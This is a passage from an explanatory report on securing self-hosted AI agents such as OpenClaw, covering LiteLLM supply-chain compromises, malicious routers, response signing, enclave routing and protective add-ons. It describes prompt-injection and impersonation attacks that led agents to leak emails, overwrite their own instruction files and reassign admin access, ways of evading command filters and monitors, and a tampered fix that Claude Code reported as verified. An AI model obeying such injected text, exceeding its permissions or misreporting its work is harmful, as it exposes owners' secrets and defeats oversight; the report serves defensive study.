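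LiteLLM's developers used the security scanner Trivy to check their code. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March as part of a wider campaign. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the Trivy compromise exposed a token for publishing to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards.

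Both versions contained malware that collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. PyPI says the malware ran on installation, so an owner could lose keys before using the router. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads at startup, which let the malware run whenever any Python program did. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware could spread through Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines.

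A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware, which kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch. FutureSearch reported the malware to PyPI. According to Integrity360, the attackers then flooded the public bug report with spam and used a LiteLLM developer's account to close it.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, while Integrity360 says the block came at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. Integrity360 also dates the discovery to 11:48, 69 minutes after that upload and so later than the block LiteLLM reports. Whichever account is right, an owner who installed either version that day should replace every key on the machine.

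People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it used fixed versions of its components, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, which repeats the developers' notice. The developers then built a new release system with isolated environments and stricter checks. They published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

Attackers got into LiteLLM's release process again on 21 October. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.107.0 contained malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely. The malware reached the Docker image as well as PyPI, so installing from the Docker image did not protect owners as it had in March. LiteLLM withdrew the release the same day.

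### A flaw that gave away provider keys

LiteLLM issues its own key to each user, so users never need the provider keys. A flaw, CVE-2026-84377, let users expose those provider keys anyway. A user could put a different destination in a request, and LiteLLM would send the request there with the provider's key attached. LiteLLM blocked some settings that users weren't supposed to change, but its list was incomplete and it didn't check settings nested inside other parts of the request.

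The first fixes came out on 9 August, and LiteLLM published its advisory on 26 August. GitHub rated the flaw moderate, presumably because an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. Even on a personal server where the agent is the only user, an attacker who gets the agent to run commands through a malicious email could use its LiteLLM key to obtain provider keys the agent was never supposed to have.

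In April, LiteLLM had fixed a very similar flaw that let a user hide the destination inside another setting. Blocking dangerous settings one at a time meant the same mistake could recur.

An intruder with administrator rights doesn't need a flaw like this, because the administrator decides where a router sends its requests. The intruder could direct them to a server that copies secrets and alters tool calls, making the private router as dangerous as a malicious one from a marketplace. Two other LiteLLM advisories concern weak authentication before version 1.84.0, so a stranger who could reach an older router might not have needed a key. An owner whose agent and router run on the same server can reduce this risk by making the router listen only on loopback.

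A reasonable update policy is to stay on a chosen version, wait a few days before routine updates, and install important security fixes sooner. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, none of the eleven LiteLLM advisories that a Python security database added on 1 October affects version 1.97.0 or later. The compromised version 1.107.0 came out three weeks later. An owner who installed every release immediately could have installed the malware, but one who never updated would still have the flaw that leaks provider keys.

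### Running the model locally

Running the model on the owner's machine avoids the need to send requests to a router or provider. The usual cheap rented server is too weak for this, since large models need expensive graphics processors. A smaller model may also be worse at resisting malicious instructions, and the agent's tools can still send data elsewhere.

The program that runs the model is another network service to protect. Ollama, a popular choice, listens on loopback by default and doesn't ask for a password. An agent in a Docker sandbox can't reach the server's loopback address, so the owner may make Ollama listen on all addresses. On a rented server without a suitable firewall, strangers can then use the model. They may also be able to delete it or replace it with one that sends the agent harmful tool calls.

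### Filters, screening and logs

An owner who uses a third-party router can check tool calls before the agent runs them. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences on commands they generated for the test.

| Defence | Altered commands | Substituted packages | Attacks that wait for a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command filter | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
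| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

A **command filter** lets the agent download only from listed websites and install only listed packages. In the test, it blocked all 1,000 harmful commands and about 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, all of which downloaded software from legitimate sites missing from the list. Without the package list, the filter would miss substituted packages.

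An attacker who knows about the filter can get around it. The researchers put harmful code on a permitted website, or placed a script on the machine and later ran it with an innocent-looking command. The filter missed all of these attacks.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar filter for websites and packages. It blocked less than half of their 400 harmful calls, probably because 123 of those calls created or edited files, and such calls usually contain no website or package to check. Between 30% and 44% of the calls it blocked were harmless.

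The filter also has to block anything it can't interpret. Claude Code lets owners add a program that checks each tool call, but if that program crashes or times out, the call still goes through the normal approval process, which lets it run if auto-approval is on.

**Anomaly screening** scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky command patterns or unusually random text. It has no copy of the model's original answer to compare with, so it can only judge whether a call looks strange. When Liu and colleagues tuned it to limit false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of altered commands but almost none of the substituted packages.

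Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the owner when attacks are rare. If a router altered one tool call in 1,000, then out of 10,000 calls the screening would flag about nine of the ten altered ones and about 670 harmless ones. Only one alarm in 76 would be real, and an owner who checked them all would probably soon stop paying attention.

An AI reviewer can consider what a call would do, but it has similar trouble with disguised attacks. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the best reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, blocked 64% of harmful calls when the router replaced the model's answer, but only 40% when the router blended the harmful call into a new answer. Harmless calls made up 21% to 26% of everything it blocked, and 41% to 53% of everything blocked by another reviewer, Kimi-2.7 Code.

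**Logs.** The owner can log each request and response, along with the router's address and a fingerprint of the original response. Each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes. If a router later proves malicious, the log can help the owner work out which credentials passed through it, though logging doesn't stop an attack. The owner should remove secrets before saving the entries and keep a copy off the server so that a command planted by the router can't delete it.

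A person who approves each call may notice a download from a strange website, but small changes are much harder to spot. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a router change one line of a software fix written through Claude Code. After the change, the website no longer neutralised harmful code submitted by visitors. All the project's tests still passed, and Claude Code reported that the fix was verified. To catch this kind of change reliably, the agent needs a way to check what the model originally wrote.

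### How signed responses work

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that a message came from the holder of the matching private key and that no one has changed it since. Email services already use signatures to detect changes made by the servers that relay a message. Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their responses in a similar way, and Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c.

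It uses one program beside the model and another beside the agent. For each response, the process is as follows:

1. The program beside the model extracts the parts the agent will act on: the tool calls, in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.
2. It puts them in a standard form and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does.
3. It signs that hash together with a hash of the request, a session identifier and the turn number.
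4. The program beside the agent repeats the calculation on what it received. It passes on the tool call only if everything matches.

Suppose the model answers the iPad request with a tool call that searches the mailbox for "iPad receipt".

| What the router does | What the program beside the agent finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the fields in a different order | The same hash | Accepted |
| Changes the search to "password reset" | A different hash | Rejected |
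| Removes the signature | No signature where it expects one | Rejected |
| Sends an old signed tool call again | The wrong session or turn | Rejected |
| Changes the explanation that accompanies the tool call | The same hash | Accepted |
| Withholds the response | Nothing arrives | The agent can't continue |

Honest routers often rearrange a response without changing its meaning, so if the provider signed the exact characters instead of a standard form, the agent would reject many genuine responses.

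To detect a missing signature, the program beside the agent must already have a record that the provider signs its responses. It also needs the provider's public key to check signatures. If this information came through the router, a malicious router could supply its own key. Luo and colleagues therefore deliver it over a direct connection to the provider or include it with the program at installation.

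A personal agent also sends ordinary text to its owner, which sign-c does not sign. If the model writes that the receipt is for an iPad Air, the router could change "Air" to "Pro" without affecting the signature. The message to the brother would be protected if the agent sent it through a tool call, because its text would be one of the signed arguments.

In replays, sign-c rejected all 411 altered coding responses, and in a separate test it accepted all 694 genuine responses. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to requests that typically took 17.8 seconds, or about 0.017%.

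These tests covered changes to spacing and field order, but not responses that arrive in pieces or routers that convert one provider's format into another's, both of which are common. An agent might therefore reject some genuine responses in everyday use.

### Why signatures don't protect secrets in requests

If the agent includes a password in its context, the router can copy it before the model produces a response to sign, so even a valid signature does not protect the password.

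Hiding the request from the router requires encryption that the router can't remove. An optional part of sign-c encrypts the message between the agent and the provider's side, so the router can read only routing information, such as the model's name. This again needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to decrypt the request. The encryption would also prevent a router from translating the message into another provider's format.

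Until then, the owner can keep some secrets out of the context. With a credential-injecting proxy, the router normally receives only a placeholder instead of the API key. This doesn't work for private emails or other material the model has to read.

No major provider appears to have started signing its tool calls since Liu and colleagues checked in April 2026. In October, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* still described signing as something providers had yet to introduce. Luo and colleagues tested sign-c with their own signing program, but an owner can't produce the provider's signature.

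### AEGIS: a router in secure hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes AEGIS, a router that needs no changes by the provider. AEGIS handles messages inside an enclave, an area of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine so that even an administrator can't normally read its memory. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave, where the operator sees token counts but not the messages.

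The owner has to know which program is running in the enclave before trusting it with a request:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code and records the program's fingerprint in a public log.
2. The owner, or a coding agent working for the owner, reviews the code, builds the program and checks that the fingerprint matches.
3. When the agent connects, the hardware supplies a signed statement of the fingerprint of the program in the enclave. This is called attestation.
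4. A small program beside the agent checks the statement. If it doesn't match, no request leaves the owner's machine.
5. The enclave decrypts the request, sends it unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and returns the answer unchanged.

AEGIS runs its check before the client sends a request. Some existing enclave routers let the client check only afterward, when a dishonest operator may already have a copy of the request.

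In the researchers' tests, the attacks described by Liu and colleagues all succeeded against an ordinary router and all failed against AEGIS. The AEGIS operator also couldn't change the model named in a request, which would prevent one way of substituting a cheaper model.

### What the researchers proved and measured

The paper proves mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the operator can't read the messages, alter them without detection or send readable text to an unapproved provider.

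For secrecy, the proof imagines that the operator chooses two messages that look identical from outside, for example in their length and timing. The client sends one, and the operator guesses which. The operator's advantage over a coin toss is no greater than the sum of its chances of doing five things:

- reading the enclave's memory
- making the enclave's program behave incorrectly
- forging the hardware's statement
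- breaking the encrypted connection between the client and the enclave
- breaking the encrypted connection between the enclave and the provider

If each of these chances is negligible, the operator's advantage is also negligible. But the proof assumes that the program in the enclave doesn't leak messages itself. The researchers support this assumption with tests and code review, and leave fully proving it for later work.

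The program was kept small to make review practical, and the part that handles messages has 851 lines of code. In a test of whether an owner could rely on a coding agent for the review, Codex found eight of ten security faults planted in a simplified version, and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but a dishonest operator would try to make a fault harder to find than the planted ones.

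AEGIS adds little delay to most requests. The median was 5.7 milliseconds for a short request, about 2 of which came from the enclave and its checks. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes, about the size of a request with images. Typical requests to real providers took around a second, so few owners would notice the delay.

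### What AEGIS still leaves exposed

AEGIS doesn't hide the size or timing of messages. Earlier research showed that an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct parts of an AI system's answer from the sizes of its encrypted pieces. A router operator is better placed to do this than most eavesdroppers, because it handles every connection and can practise on text it already knows. Padding messages to a standard size would help, but AEGIS doesn't yet do it.

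The provider still receives the request in readable form. The tests included OpenRouter, a service that could read and change any request AEGIS forwarded to it. AEGIS protects a whole chain only if every router in it offers the same kind of protection.

Provider keys also remain outside the enclave, on the part of the machine that the operator controls. An intruder there could steal them, as with LiteLLM, but still couldn't read other people's messages through AEGIS. The security of those messages depends on Amazon's enclave hardware, and researchers have broken other companies' enclaves.

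AEGIS is a research prototype, and customers can't benefit from it until a third-party operator adopts it. A reseller that makes money by substituting cheaper models has little reason to adopt it. Owners who want attested hardware now can use services such as Tinfoil or Privatemode, which run models inside it and let customers check the system before sending a request. But these services offer only the models they host, so an owner who wants Claude or GPT still has to trust the company that provides it and any router in between.

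## Disagreement over default settings and what counts as a vulnerability

A stranger who gets an agent to email out a password may not have exploited a bug, since the agent is allowed to read the password and send email. OpenClaw's maintainers generally treat such cases as expected behaviour. Critics reply that the default settings leave ordinary owners exposed to these attacks. The disagreement affects which problems the maintainers fix and which they leave to owners.

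### One trusted operator per gateway

OpenClaw's trust model assumes that each gateway serves one operator or a team whose members trust each other. According to OpenClaw, people who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. Anyone who can message an agent can get it to use its tools, and anyone who can edit the gateway's files counts as a trusted operator.

Under this model, a finding counts as a vulnerability only if it lets someone get past a control that OpenClaw promises to enforce, such as the login, the sandbox or a rule about which tools the agent may use. OpenClaw's published list of findings that don't qualify includes prompt injection that doesn't bypass such a control, and one user of a shared gateway reading another's conversations.

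The two most important defaults here are that commands on the gateway's machine or a paired node run without approval and that the sandbox is off. OpenClaw calls the lack of approval "intentional UX" (user experience), and TechSpot noted that version 2.0 left the sandbox off by default.

Turning approvals on gives limited protection. An approval covers the exact command and, where possible, one script file that the command runs. If the script loads a second file, an attacker may be able to change that file after the owner approves the command. OpenClaw therefore recommends the sandbox or a separate machine for owners who need a strong barrier.

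Safer defaults would make the agent less useful. AWS describes the sandboxed agent in its server image as mainly a basic chatbot.

### The 746 reports closed as invalid

The maintainers wrote down the trust model partly to cope with the number of reports they received. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger gave figures for security advisories from 10 January to 30 April 2026. GitHub projects use these advisories to receive and publish reports of flaws. The middle row of the table is derived from the other two.

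| Severity rating | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) |

OpenClaw receives about 12 security reports a day. Steinberger thinks it gets so many because finding a flaw in a famous project helps a researcher's career. Some of the invalid reports were about plugins executing code, or about harm that could be done by someone who already had the gateway token. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had similar trouble. They stopped paying for bug reports in January after receiving many that sounded technical but described nothing exploitable.

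The maintainers judged the reports by their own trust model, so the figures show how much sorting they had to do but don't independently show that 57% of the reports were wrong. A researcher could reproducibly demonstrate that an email gets the agent to send out a password and still have the report closed. The number of accepted reports is also high, at nearly five published advisories a day.

### The critics' case

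The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw has security pages and tries to keep its users alert, but that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the problems. An owner who installs the agent to sort email may never learn that there is a trust model, and will get the default settings.

*ASTELD* argues that the features that opened OpenClaw to non-technical people also created its most serious vulnerabilities. It names the chat-app interface, the single program with access to the whole system, and the marketplace where anyone could publish a skill. The marketplace supports this argument, since ClawHavoc depended on it. The argument applies less well to CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that leaked gateway tokens. That was a programming mistake in the control page, and OpenClaw fixed it without making the agent much harder to use.

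Version 2.0 added shared sessions, which gave critics another argument. An administrator can let someone participate fully in a session or limit them to reading it, suggesting messages or writing drafts. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes session ownership and visibility as "usability features, not security boundaries", although these options look like permissions.

By default, an OpenClaw agent running outside the sandbox can search every session on the gateway. If two housemates share an agent and one hides a session about a medical bill, the other can ask the agent to look for the bill in a new session, and it may find it. The owner can narrow this setting, but OpenClaw advises people who need real separation to use separate agents or gateways.

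A session's creator can also make it public. Anyone with the session's ordinary web address can then read its messages, including any added afterwards, without signing in. Someone who makes a session public to share a holiday plan and keeps using it could reveal something private weeks later.

United Nations University accepts that a single-user design is right for a personal assistant, but calls it a security failure when an organisation shares the agent. It warns that the default session mode puts everyone's conversations into one context, which can expose one user's history, files and API keys to another. OpenClaw's restrictive configuration separates conversations by sender, but OpenClaw cautions that this helps privacy and doesn't limit what each sender can make the agent do.

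### Three cases

The reverse-proxy fault, which made strangers look like programs on the gateway's machine, counts as a vulnerability on either view, because the strangers weren't trusted operators and nobody had chosen to let them in. The maintainers changed the code instead of relying on owners to configure their proxies correctly. This supports the critics' point about defaults, because the change also protects owners who never read the security guide.

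A malicious email is harder to classify. Suppose a stranger emails the agent, posing as the owner's sister, and asks for the streaming password. The owner has followed the trust model, with one person, one gateway and no shared chats. The agent is allowed to read the note containing the password and to send email, so OpenClaw would probably close a report of the leak as prompt injection alone. The result would be different if the email made the agent bypass a security control. Snyk, a security company, lists a flaw of this kind, which let a manipulated model change protected operator settings.

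The maintainers can fairly say that no patch to OpenClaw will make a model reliably refuse a stranger's request. But OpenClaw's own advice is to assume the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage, and its default settings do little to achieve this. If an email persuades the agent to run a malicious program, no approval prompt or sandbox will stop it by default. Safer defaults would help less with the streaming password, because a sandboxed agent with access to the notes and the mailbox could still send the password.

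The maintainers' case is strongest when an owner shares the agent in a chat group. Suppose the owner adds it to a football team's group to organise matches and lets every member give it orders. A teammate asks for the owner's bank statements, and the agent posts them. The teammate didn't have to break in, because the owner had let the whole team use an agent that could read the statements. OpenClaw warns about this and recommends a separate agent with few tools for shared channels. Still, an owner might reasonably expect an assistant to keep bank statements private, and features that encourage sharing make that mistake more likely.

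### The "Agents of Chaos" experiment

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment in which twenty researchers shared six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and tried to make them misbehave. It is separate from the similarly titled November survey by Truong-Le and colleagues. Each agent ran on its own rented virtual machine and could use email, Discord and the command line. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

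Shapira and colleagues list ten vulnerabilities. An agent called Ash gave 124 email records to someone who wasn't its owner. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to "share" emails containing a social security number and bank details, but sent the same emails when a researcher asked it to "forward" them. One researcher changed their Discord name to match that of Ash's owner and messaged Ash in a new channel. Ash mistook the researcher for its owner, overwrote its own instruction files and reassigned administrator access.

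The paper also lists six cases in which the agents behaved safely. Ash rejected at least 14 disguised instructions, some hidden in images. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from a researcher posing as their owner, although their check of the sender's identity was circular.

Steinberger objected that the researchers had run OpenClaw with administrator rights, guardrails disabled and no sandbox, and then presented the results as what users get "out of the box".

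Shapira and colleagues disclosed most of this in the original paper. They wrote that the agents had unrestricted use of the command line, administrator rights in some cases and no limits on their tools, and they listed these among the project's own choices. But their description of the setup didn't mention that OpenClaw advises against sharing an agent with untrusted people, and their abstract referred to "realistic deployment settings". In the revised version, they added that the settings differed from the defaults and that the setup didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. They call the result a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system" but kept the phrase about realistic settings in the abstract.

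Steinberger was right that this wasn't a normal personal installation. However, OpenClaw had no sandbox by default, and the separate virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' computers. Administrator rights don't explain the email leaks, because an agent needs only mailbox access to forward a message.

Letting strangers talk to the agents was the more important choice. OpenClaw's list of permitted senders could have kept them out. By default, OpenClaw doesn't use Discord display names to identify people on that list, so the person posing as the owner would probably have failed too.

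The experiment is therefore good evidence for the maintainers' warning about sharing an agent. It is weaker evidence about agents with a single owner, but those agents are also at risk, since Varonis later obtained credentials from an OpenClaw agent by email alone. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't try to measure how often agents fail.

### What users and developers reported

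In October 2026, Akhond and colleagues published a study of the security problems that OpenClaw's users and developers had described publicly. They collected over 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. Two language models screened the posts, and people checked the 1,218 that both models had flagged. The final sample was 162 posts and 180 GitHub issues.

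Two annotators matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of types of software weakness, and a third person settled disagreements. A report could contain several weaknesses, so the total came to 521.

| Category | Typical problem | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weak logins, or an agent exceeding its permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure | Keys, chats or files becoming visible to others | 96 | 18.4% |
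| Injection | Outside text changing what the agent does | 87 | 16.7% |
| Execution | Unsafe skills, plugins or installations | 61 | 11.7% |
| Secrets | Poorly protected keys and passwords | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | Services open to the internet | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resources | Loops and runaway spending | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | Missing logs or alerts | 18 | 3.5% |

These shares describe what people complained about, and Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could exploit each weakness. The injection category also includes ordinary failures to check input, so prompt injection accounts for less than 16.7%.

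The study may have missed some relevant posts. The researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study. But if 1% of the roughly 24,000 excluded posts were relevant, the study would have missed about 240, and a random sample of 200 would still have a 13% chance of containing none.

Both sides can cite these findings. Only half of the GitHub issues with a security label described a concrete security concern, which fits the maintainers' complaint about poor reports. However, these were public issues, while Steinberger's figures cover advisories. The researchers also counted weaknesses that OpenClaw would class as the owner's choice, such as running without a sandbox.

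The Reddit comments contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. Of these, 27% were to limit the agent's access, 17% to isolate it from the rest of the machine, and 10% to have a person approve its actions. Users often advised each other to add protections that the default settings leave off.

### The Trail of Bits audit

The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that looks for flaws in open-source software. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits acknowledges that AI models now produce so many findings that maintainers struggle to separate real flaws from plausible false ones. OpenAI says that security engineers in the programme review the findings before maintainers see them.

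ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises OpenClaw's own account from September, reports 24 confirmed flaws. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support release 2026.7.33.

Four causes came up repeatedly. The examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the audit.

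| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Permissions didn't carry through every step of a request | A user with limited access gives the agent a task, and a second agent completes it with full access |
| OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing | A rule blocks a tool under one name, but the agent can call it by another |
| OpenClaw checked one thing and then used another | It approves one file and opens a different one |
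| Running tasks kept permissions that the owner had withdrawn | A former colleague's overnight job continues after losing access |

Some of these mistakes had appeared before, in Claw Chain's file flaws and in the sessions that stayed open after an owner replaced the gateway token. OpenClaw had fixed those by the end of April, but the audit still found similar flaws.

All four causes involve controls that the maintainers promise OpenClaw will enforce, so the flaws count as vulnerabilities under their definition. The auditors found no critical flaws, which fits Steinberger's view that reports of such flaws are usually exaggerated, but they examined the code after months of repairs. OpenAI has a stake in the result, since it gives OpenClaw free use of its models and employs Steinberger, who runs a team there called Claw Labs.

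The audit doesn't settle the disagreement over default settings. An agent that runs a stranger's command without asking its owner is working as designed, so an audit for broken controls would probably not count this behavior as a flaw.

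## A protected deployment worked through, and what to do after a break-in

Suppose a freelance web developer rents a small cloud server for an agent that reads client email, keeps a calendar and writes code. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises against giving one agent unrestricted access, so the developer sets up three agents on the same gateway, one for each job.

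| Decision | Choice | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents may read | New client email, one calendar and one code project | Searches of old mail and other projects |
| Accounts | A separate account for each job, with narrow permissions | Time spent on setup |
| How the owner reaches the gateway | Telegram for orders, an SSH tunnel for the control page | Changing settings from a phone |
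| Where commands run | In a sandbox, for the code agent only | Use of other programs on the server |
| Outside addresses | The calendar service, the code-hosting site and one package library | Web searches |
| Model | One provider, reached directly with a prepaid key | Automatic switching during an outage |
| Approval | The owner sends every email and accepts every code change | Replies and releases while the owner is asleep |

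Anyone can send the owner an email, so the mail agent has the fewest permissions. An ordinary script copies new client messages into a folder that this agent can read but not change. The agent never has the mailbox's OAuth token, and it can't run commands or open web pages.

OpenClaw suggests having a reader agent without tools summarise untrusted text for the main agent. But the summary could repeat an attacker's instruction, so in this example the mail agent can write only to the owner. If a client moves a meeting, the owner has to tell the calendar agent. This takes an extra message, but it keeps clients' emails away from an agent that could leak them in a calendar invitation.

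The code agent can propose changes to one project, and the code-hosting site requires the owner to accept them. IMDA prefers this kind of enforced approval to an instruction in the agent's prompt, which the agent might forget or bypass. An intruder who turned off OpenClaw's own approvals still couldn't accept a change on the hosting site.

The code agent runs commands in the sandbox without asking for approval, because the owner would soon stop reading dozens of approval prompts for routine tests. The starting configuration in OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* blocks all commands, so it wouldn't work for a coding agent. It also leaves the main session outside the sandbox. Since this owner allows commands, every session of the code agent has to run inside the sandbox.

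A filtering proxy limits which addresses the sandbox can contact, but it doesn't prevent every leak. If the proxy allows a code-hosting site, an attacker could give the agent a login for the attacker's own project on that site and tell it to upload files there.

The gateway keeps the model key outside the sandbox, but the agents can still spend money with it. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes an agent using its owner's model account to run an evaluation for an attacker without revealing the key. Prepaid credit limits how much can be spent this way.

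The owner installs the gateway directly on the server and sets it to listen only on loopback. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway that detects it is in a container listens on all addresses if the owner omits this setting.

IMDA also advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially if it can run commands. That conflicts with the main reason for renting an always-on server. As a compromise, the mail agent works overnight and the code agent runs only when the owner is awake.

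### Which controls work against which attacks

The table shows what each control would do by itself. "Stops" means that the control blocks the attack if the owner has set it up correctly, and "limits" means that it makes the attack harder or reduces the damage.

| Control | Exposed gateway | Stolen gateway token | Hostile email | Malicious skill | Dishonest router | Sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
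| Gateway on loopback, reached over SSH | Stops | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Little data and narrow accounts | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Sandbox | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does nothing |
| List of permitted addresses | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does nothing |
| Direct connection to the model provider | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing |
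| Owner sends email and accepts code | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| No skills from outside | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Limits |

The six attacks reach the agent in different ways, so no single control stops them all. Closing the gateway keeps strangers out, but the owner's script still brings in a hostile email. A sandbox can contain a command from that email, but someone with the gateway token can turn the sandbox off. Connecting directly to the model provider removes the risk of a dishonest router but has no effect on the other five attacks.

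Narrow accounts and the owner's approval help in every column because they limit what an attacker can do after getting in. They don't stop any of the attacks completely. An intruder could still read this week's client email, and the owner could accept a harmful code change that looks correct.

Nothing in the table stops a hostile email or a stolen token. The owner can block the known ways of stealing a token by updating OpenClaw, but the example deployment relies on several partial controls against hostile email.

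The list of permitted addresses does nothing after a sandbox escape because the filtering proxy runs on the same server, and the escaped program may be able to bypass it. IMDA recommends keeping outbound limits, logs and the emergency stop where the agent can't change them. Moving the proxy to a second small server would therefore change that entry to "limits", but the second server would add a rental cost. A Microsoft guide proposes running OpenClaw in a very small virtual machine, which is harder to escape than an ordinary container because it doesn't share the server's operating-system kernel.

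### What the built-in audit can check

The command `openclaw security audit` checks for unsafe settings and file permissions. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists its possible findings, which include a gateway open to the network without a login, chats where strangers can reach powerful tools, and an OpenClaw folder that syncs to Dropbox or iCloud. The audit also warns about gateway passwords shorter than 24 characters.

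Adding `--deep` makes the audit contact the running gateway and scan the code of plugins and skills. The scan covers up to 500 source files of each one and skips any file larger than one megabyte, so it would probably have skipped the oversized malicious file that Unit 42 found in a ClawHub skill.

The `--fix` option makes only a few repairs, such as tightening file permissions and restricting open group chats. It doesn't replace keys, disable tools, close an exposed gateway or remove skills, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

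Owners can hide findings they have accepted. With OpenClaw's default command settings, the agent can also hide findings without approval, so a hostile email could lead it to hide a warning. The report would still show that someone had filtered it.

An agent can still be unsafe when the audit report is clean. The published list has no check for a router that alters answers, a false address in the agent's memory or a key that someone has already copied. The audit also can't inspect the owner's laptop or hosting account.

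The owner can check some of this by trying things that should fail. OpenClaw recommends confirming after each change that an unauthorised sender or browser can't get in. IMDA suggests asking the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to read. If the agent can open the file, the restriction isn't working, even if the settings look correct.

### Protective add-ons

OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks in a 47-scenario test cited in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026). Several research groups have built add-ons to stop more.

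The most ambitious is ClawKeeper (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has three parts: a skill that gives the agent safety rules, a plugin that checks settings and records activity, and a "watcher". The watcher is a second OpenClaw agent that receives the first agent's messages and tool calls as they happen. If it detects danger, it signals the first agent to pause and ask the owner.

The researchers tested ClawKeeper and seven existing add-ons on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories. Two people judged whether each defence had worked.

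| Attack category | ClawKeeper | Best existing add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% |
| Leaks of credentials and private data | 85% | 70% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 85% | 60% |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% |
| Changes to configuration files | 90% | 65% |
| Existing weaknesses in the setup | 85% | 65% |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% |

ClawKeeper blocked 123 of the 140 attacks. The comparison leaves out OpenClaw without any add-on, so it doesn't show how many attacks the model would have refused on its own. All 140 cases were attacks, so the test also can't show how often ClawKeeper would interrupt harmless work. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, and an attacker who had studied ClawKeeper might do better.

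In a separate test, the watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it learned from 100 new attacks. Because the watcher is independent of the agent, an attacker can't remove it by telling the agent to delete it, as they can with a safety skill. The watcher reads everything the agent does, so owners who use one run by another company have to trust that company with their private messages. Running one on their own server takes about as much computing power as a second OpenClaw.

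Removing features can also improve security. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) found that a more restricted agent called SeClaw reduced the attack success rate from 67.2% to 29.6% with one model. The paper attributes part of the improvement to SeClaw's smaller feature set, including its lack of plugins bundled with skills.

Aegis4All, a skill made by Zheng and colleagues, guides non-technical owners through safer settings. It raised a Linux installation's score from 58 to 76 out of 100 and a Windows installation's from 62.5 to 76.5. These scores come from Aegis4All's own checklist and don't measure resistance to attacks. The first scan found the Linux machine's sandbox off, and the listed repairs don't include turning it on.

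Some add-ons write new defences after an attack succeeds. On OpenClaw, *CAITLYN* (2026) blocked a malicious search result that all the fixed defences in its test had accepted, but it did not cover one family of attacks. An owner could reasonably add such a tool to the example deployment, but it wouldn't justify giving the agents accounts with broader access.

### Official advice

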